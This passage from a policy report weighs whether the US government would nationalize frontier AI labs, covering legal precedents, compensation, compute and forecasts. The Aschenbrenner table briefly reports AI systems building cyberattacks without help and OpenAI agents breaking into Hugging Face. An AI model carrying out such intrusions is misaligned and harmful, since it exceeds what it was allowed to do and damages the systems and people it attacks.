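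The program is also small compared with the industry's spending. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, gives its headline figure as $5 billion, a tenth of what OpenAI alone committed to spend on computing in 2026. Some of that may not be new funding. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, writes that Darío Gil, who leads the program, disputes reports that his office was diverting other research funds to it.

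Genesis depends on the companies that a national project would replace. In October 2026, Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others contributed AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The government is therefore much more a user of their technology than a competitor. The program could still make a national project easier to start later, because it gives the Energy Department experience running AI at laboratories that already protect nuclear secrets.

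Europe is closer to having suitable hardware. It plans seven AI "gigafactories", large computing centers that would cost about €30 billion in total, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (November 2026). The European Commission originally planned for each to have around 100,000 advanced chips. If those chips were as fast as H100s, one center could perform 10^26 operations in about a month, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models required.

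A gigafactory could therefore train a frontier model in principle, but only if it did little else for weeks, and the plan is for many companies and researchers to share the centers. Developers also use a lot of computing on experiments before the final training run, and Europe would need a team that knew which experiments to do. Mistral is the obvious candidate, but it is a private company, so even a European model trained with public money would probably belong to shareholders.

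## What would lead governments to take over, and what stands in the way

No government program now under way would take frontier development away from companies. The best-known forecast of such a program comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted "some form of government AGI project" in the United States by 2027 or 2028.

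### Aschenbrenner's forecast

His main argument is military. He expects superintelligence to make the whole US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and he can't imagine a government leaving such a weapon to a start-up. He also argues that no private company can protect its models from Chinese spies, that no chief executive should command so much power, and that competing firms won't stop to fix safety problems. He thinks regulation would be too slow once officials had to make urgent decisions every week based on ambiguous evidence.

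Aschenbrenner based his timing on two cases in which the government did little for a long time and then a great deal at once. In early March 2020, New York's mayor was still encouraging people to see Broadway shows, and within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP to deal with Covid. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939, but a full-scale American effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner therefore expected a frightening demonstration of AI, growing alarm in Washington around 2026 or 2027, and then a sudden response.

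| What he expected | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems by itself | Largely: Mythos could build attacks without help, and OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Alarm among senior officials | Yes, enough to shut down Fable 5 |
| A more or less voluntary merger of the leading developers | No: they signed a joint accord but still compete |
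| Trillions of dollars from Congress for chips and power | No: companies are paying for their own data centers |
| A coalition of democracies behind the project | No: the Paris Call contains only voluntary promises |

He was right about the alarm, and about hacking as a possible cause. The response he predicted has not come, but his forecast has two years left, and he expected the response to come suddenly. The forecast is also hard to prove wrong because he left the form of the response open. It could be a joint venture, or an arrangement like the Pentagon's with Lockheed Martin, in which a private company does the work under contract.

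His two precedents were also easier than merging AI developers would be. In 2020 Congress was mostly giving money away. The Manhattan Project didn't have to take over an existing industry, because no company was building atomic bombs. A merger would require some of the world's most valuable companies to give up control of their main product.

### Control without ownership

Later in 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, forecast instead that the US government would rely on soft nationalization, gaining control gradually as its security worries grew, and would take ownership only as a last resort. They listed thirteen kinds of measures it could combine, including oversight, limits on customers, security rules for staff and direction of computing power.

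Events so far fit this forecast better. The government excluded Anthropic as a supplier, restricted its models through export law and vetted the first users of GPT-5.6, all without taking a stake in either company. But this is only weak evidence against Aschenbrenner, who also expected little to happen until shortly before the project began.

The two forecasts differ most about what officials would do if they believed superintelligence was close. Critics of Cheng and Katzke think a government that was frightened enough would find a way around any legal or economic obstacle. Cheng and Katzke reply that politicians rarely go from ordinary regulation to a total takeover within months. They expect officials to spend two to five years trying milder measures and seeing whether those are enough. That reasonably describes how governments usually behave, but their forecast depends on AI progressing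 slowly enough to allow that time.

### Four possible triggers

The Cairo Review lists four developments that could push the US government toward much greater control: a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, a loss of visibility into what developers are doing, military dependence, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

Anthropic says Mythos has already crossed such a threshold. The government responded by restricting access to Anthropic's models, which was enough for its purposes, and didn't try to run the company. Owning Anthropic wouldn't have stopped Zhipu from publishing a model with similar hacking abilities.

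A disaster would create more pressure than a warning. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. If such an event happened, the experts saw a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 15% by 2031, although combining medians is crude. Most forecasters expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error in critical infrastructure, and either would give security agencies a strong claim to take charge.

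Officials could easily learn of a dangerous training run too late, though there is no public evidence that this has happened. The federal duty to report large runs ended in January 2025, so a company could use a much stronger model internally for months without telling anyone in government. If officials discovered a hidden run, they would be more likely to demand reports and inspectors than to seize the company, because reports and inspectors would fix the problem directly.

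The armed forces and intelligence agencies already use frontier models, and Trump gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude, which suggests it was not easy to replace. But a government that depends on a supplier usually signs long contracts with it, as with Lockheed Martin's F-35 fighters, rather than taking it over. Nuclear weapons are an exception, since companies make components but, as Situational Awareness notes, are never allowed to possess a completed weapon. If officials came to see a model as a finished weapon, they would probably demand custody of its weights, whoever owned the developer.

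China is only months behind the United States in AI. A clear Chinese lead would make American officials much more willing to compel companies. Five of the eleven participants made this point at a forecasting workshop described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. But a Chinese lead would also give officials a reason for caution, because a takeover might slow American developers just when they needed to catch up. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States created NASA but left private contractors to build most of its rockets.

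The government could also become an owner by rescuing a failed developer, as Schneier and Sanders propose. Officials might reach the same result without planning to, by guaranteeing a failing company's debts in exchange for board seats.

### Paying the owners

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation", which normally means the market value at the time. The November valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic add up to $2.75 trillion, more than a third of what the federal government spends in a year.

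In an emergency, the government would still have to compensate the owners, but it might pay them later, since it can usually take property first and let them sue for payment afterward. Congress could pass a law to provide the money or set up a special process for claims, but only a constitutional amendment could abolish the right to compensation.

The government could spend much less by taking only what it needed, such as a copy of a model's weights, instead of the whole company. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so Anthropic could probably claim compensation if officials copied its weights. But Anthropic would still have the model and its customers, so a copy should cost far less than the company. Regulating first could also reduce what the government has to pay, since owners rarely get compensation when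 a safety rule makes their business less valuable.

A temporary takeover could be expensive too. The government seized coal mines in 1943 to prevent a strike, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) the Supreme Court made it pay for losses at one of them. If courts applied that ruling to a company like OpenAI, which lost $10.9 billion in one quarter, the government might owe billions of dollars for a few months of control.

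### What a president can seize without Congress

The main limit on a president acting alone is a Supreme Court ruling from the Korean War. In April 1952, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike that he said would endanger the troops. The Court ruled against him, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that a president needs authority from the Constitution or an act of Congress to seize private property, and that Truman had neither.

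Courts now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson thought a president's power was greatest with Congress's approval, uncertain when Congress had said nothing, and weakest when the president acted against its wishes. He put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had passed laws setting out other ways to seize property, and Truman hadn't followed them.

A president who seized an AI developer today would probably face the same objection. Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. A 1948 law still lets the president take over a plant or other facility, with fair payment, if its owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. But it applies to "articles or materials" whose purchase Congress has authorized exclusively for military use. Government lawyers might argue that a military version of Claude qualifies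 and that a data center is a facility. That argument would be a considerable stretch because Claude is mainly a commercial product.

Declaring an emergency wouldn't give the president new authority to take over AI development, because a declaration only activates powers that Congress has already granted. Truman lost the steel seizure case even during the Korean War. An act of Congress would provide that authority, leaving only the question of payment.

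The more practical weakness of *Youngstown* is that a similar ruling could come too late to protect an AI developer. Truman held the steel mills for less than two months and then gave them back largely unchanged. A government that seized an AI developer could copy every model and research record on the first day. A court could order the government to return or destroy the copies, but the company could not easily check that it had complied.

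### Knowledge the government can't seize

If a government seized a developer, its researchers could leave, as DuPont left Hanford, and take their knowledge with them. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier developer, argues that much of this knowledge isn't written down. Training runs fail or succeed for reasons that nobody fully understands, and a few specialists know which experiments are worth trying. Many of these people are rich, and they can change employers easily because California doesn't enforce noncompete agreements.

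jhallard imagines what might happen if the government forced Anthropic to retrain Claude without its refusals. The company complies, but staff work less hard and the job takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior researchers resign within a month, probably starting with those who work on safety. Others have to take over systems they don't understand, new models arrive late, and customers and investors start to leave. The government rescues the company in exchange for more control, but the extra procedures slow the company further. The government ends up controlling a developer that is no longer at the frontier.

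Anthropic's experience in 2026 partly tests this story. After months of conflict with the government, it had the top-ranked model in November and raised a record sum from investors, so political risk alone was evidently less damaging than jhallard feared. But Anthropic was resisting the government, which may have helped keep its staff loyal, and nobody has yet forced it to build a model its researchers object to.

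A war might make reluctant researchers more willing to work for the government. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, and researchers who would quit over domestic surveillance might stay to defend the country. Congress could offer higher pay, or ban private frontier research so that the government became the main employer, but it couldn't easily force civilians to do creative work well.

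Automation would weaken this obstacle more than any law would. If AI systems did most AI research, much of the expertise would be in the models and the records of their experiments, which a government can seize. Aschenbrenner expects most employees of AI developers to be replaceable by the time superintelligence arrives. A takeover would then be more practical just when officials had the strongest reason to attempt one.

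### Rented computers and imported chips

Taking over OpenAI or Anthropic would give the government very few computers, because both companies rent nearly all their computing capacity. The government would take over their leases and the payments due on them. Google DeepMind uses its parent company's computers, so officials would have to separate it from Google's other businesses or take over Google as well.

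In an emergency, the president could try to use the Defense Production Act to direct data center space to a government project. According to jhallard, moving existing capacity to another developer could take weeks, while new chip orders take months or years. Congress could pay for public data centers, but not in time for a crisis that had already begun. It also couldn't give orders to the Dutch and Taiwanese companies that supply the chipmaking machines and chips.

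These arrangements make it harder for a government to own AI development but easier to control it. If a developer rents its computers, the government can cut off access to them without seizing any of the developer's property. Officials who wanted to stop a training run might need the cooperation of only one or two cloud companies.

### Political opposition

Most American politicians still prefer private development, and the companies can afford to lobby against a takeover. Three participants in the IAPS workshop thought the political climate ruled out nationalization. But by June 2026, Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, was saying that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" and that he had been warning other executives for six months, according to Lichtenberg. He worried about public anger at companies that boast of replacing workers with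 AI. Steve Bannon's podcast, popular with Trump's supporters, has repeatedly attacked AI companies over jobs and concentrated power.

Polls show broad support for regulating AI. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024, 58% were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in spring 2025, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. These results aren't a reliable guide to opinion on a takeover, because someone who wants stricter rules for OpenAI may trust the government even less to run it, and because both surveys came before Mythos.

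Opinion in Congress can change quickly in a crisis. On September 29, 2008, the House rejected a $700 billion rescue of the financial system. Share prices fell sharply, and the House passed an amended version four days later. But the banks wanted that money, whereas a government takeover of AI development would have to happen about as quickly over the companies' objections, unless the companies had decided they wanted the government's protection.

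### Bills that mention nationalization

At least two congressional proposals mention nationalization as a contingency. One is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would create a testing program in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The program would also develop options for managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures".

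The clause only calls for a study and gives nobody the power to seize a company. More immediately, the bill's other provisions would require developers to hand over their code, training data and weights on request, and would bar them from releasing a model unless they cooperated. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day. A government that already held copies of the leading models would have less need to take over the companies that made them.

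Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included a similar program in a March 2026 discussion draft, which uses the same words about nationalization, according to the Cairo Review. FAI's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) objects that requiring companies to share their weights would create another target for spies. It points out that the Energy Department suffered 159 successful cyber intrusions between 2010 and 2014, and that foreign hackers breached one of its nuclear weapons plants in July 2025. That record also weakens Aschenbrenner's argument that models would be safer in a government project.

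Neither proposal has become law, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill will lapse in January, but interest in federal oversight has continued. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would cover the development of frontier models as well as their deployment.

### What forecasters expect

The IAPS workshop produced the most careful forecast of a government project. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US policy estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system able to make AI research ten times faster. They assumed that this system would first appear in the United States by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped and acquired the finished model.

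Metaculus and Kalshi have questions that are more directly about a takeover. People submit probabilities on Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) and bet money on Kalshi. PredictMarketCap (2026) and Octagon AI have recorded Kalshi's odds. The table also includes the Forecasting Research Institute's question about restrictions on releases.

| Source | What would have to happen | Probability | Date | Forecasters |
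|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS workshop | A US government-led project builds and acquires the first system of the kind described above | 34% | 2025 | 11 |
| Metaculus | The US government takes control of a US AI company or project before 2029 | 20%, later 23% | November 2025, June 2026 | 82 in November |
| Kalshi | The US government takes operational control of a private AI company or project before 2030 | 37%, later 40% | March 2026, June 2026 | Unknown; 419 contracts traded by June |
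| Forecasting Research Institute | The US, UK or EU restricts an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030 | 50% | May–June 2026 | Median of an expert panel |

None of these figures is reliable enough to settle the question. A Kalshi contract pays one dollar, so 419 contracts represent only a few hundred dollars in bets. Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024) is even less reliable, because its 75% chance of "soft nationalization" at some frontier company comes from just three forecasters. The Metaculus question on government control has more forecasters, but "control" could mean anything from a veto over releases to running the company. All the figures predate the White House accord and Amodei's proposal for compulsory waits.

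The IAPS participants were very uncertain, with an average 90% range of 11% to 61%. The policy experts' estimates averaged 40% and the professional forecasters' averaged 28%, according to IAPS's *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*. Participants also saw data on 35 earlier American technologies. The government had led 78% of the very large projects but only 23% of past AI advances, and weighting all five categories of technology equally gave 59%. Most participants raised their estimates after seeing the data, but the estimates stayed well below 59%.

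They gave nationalization a 4% chance, compared with 14% for a consortium of developers led by the government and 9% for a single contractor. The 4% covers only a project that moves from a company to a government laboratory partway through development. A seizure before the project began would count as a government laboratory, which they also gave a 4% chance, and a seizure after the model was finished would not count at all. Three participants thought the government was more likely to act at that late stage, once it could see what the company had built.
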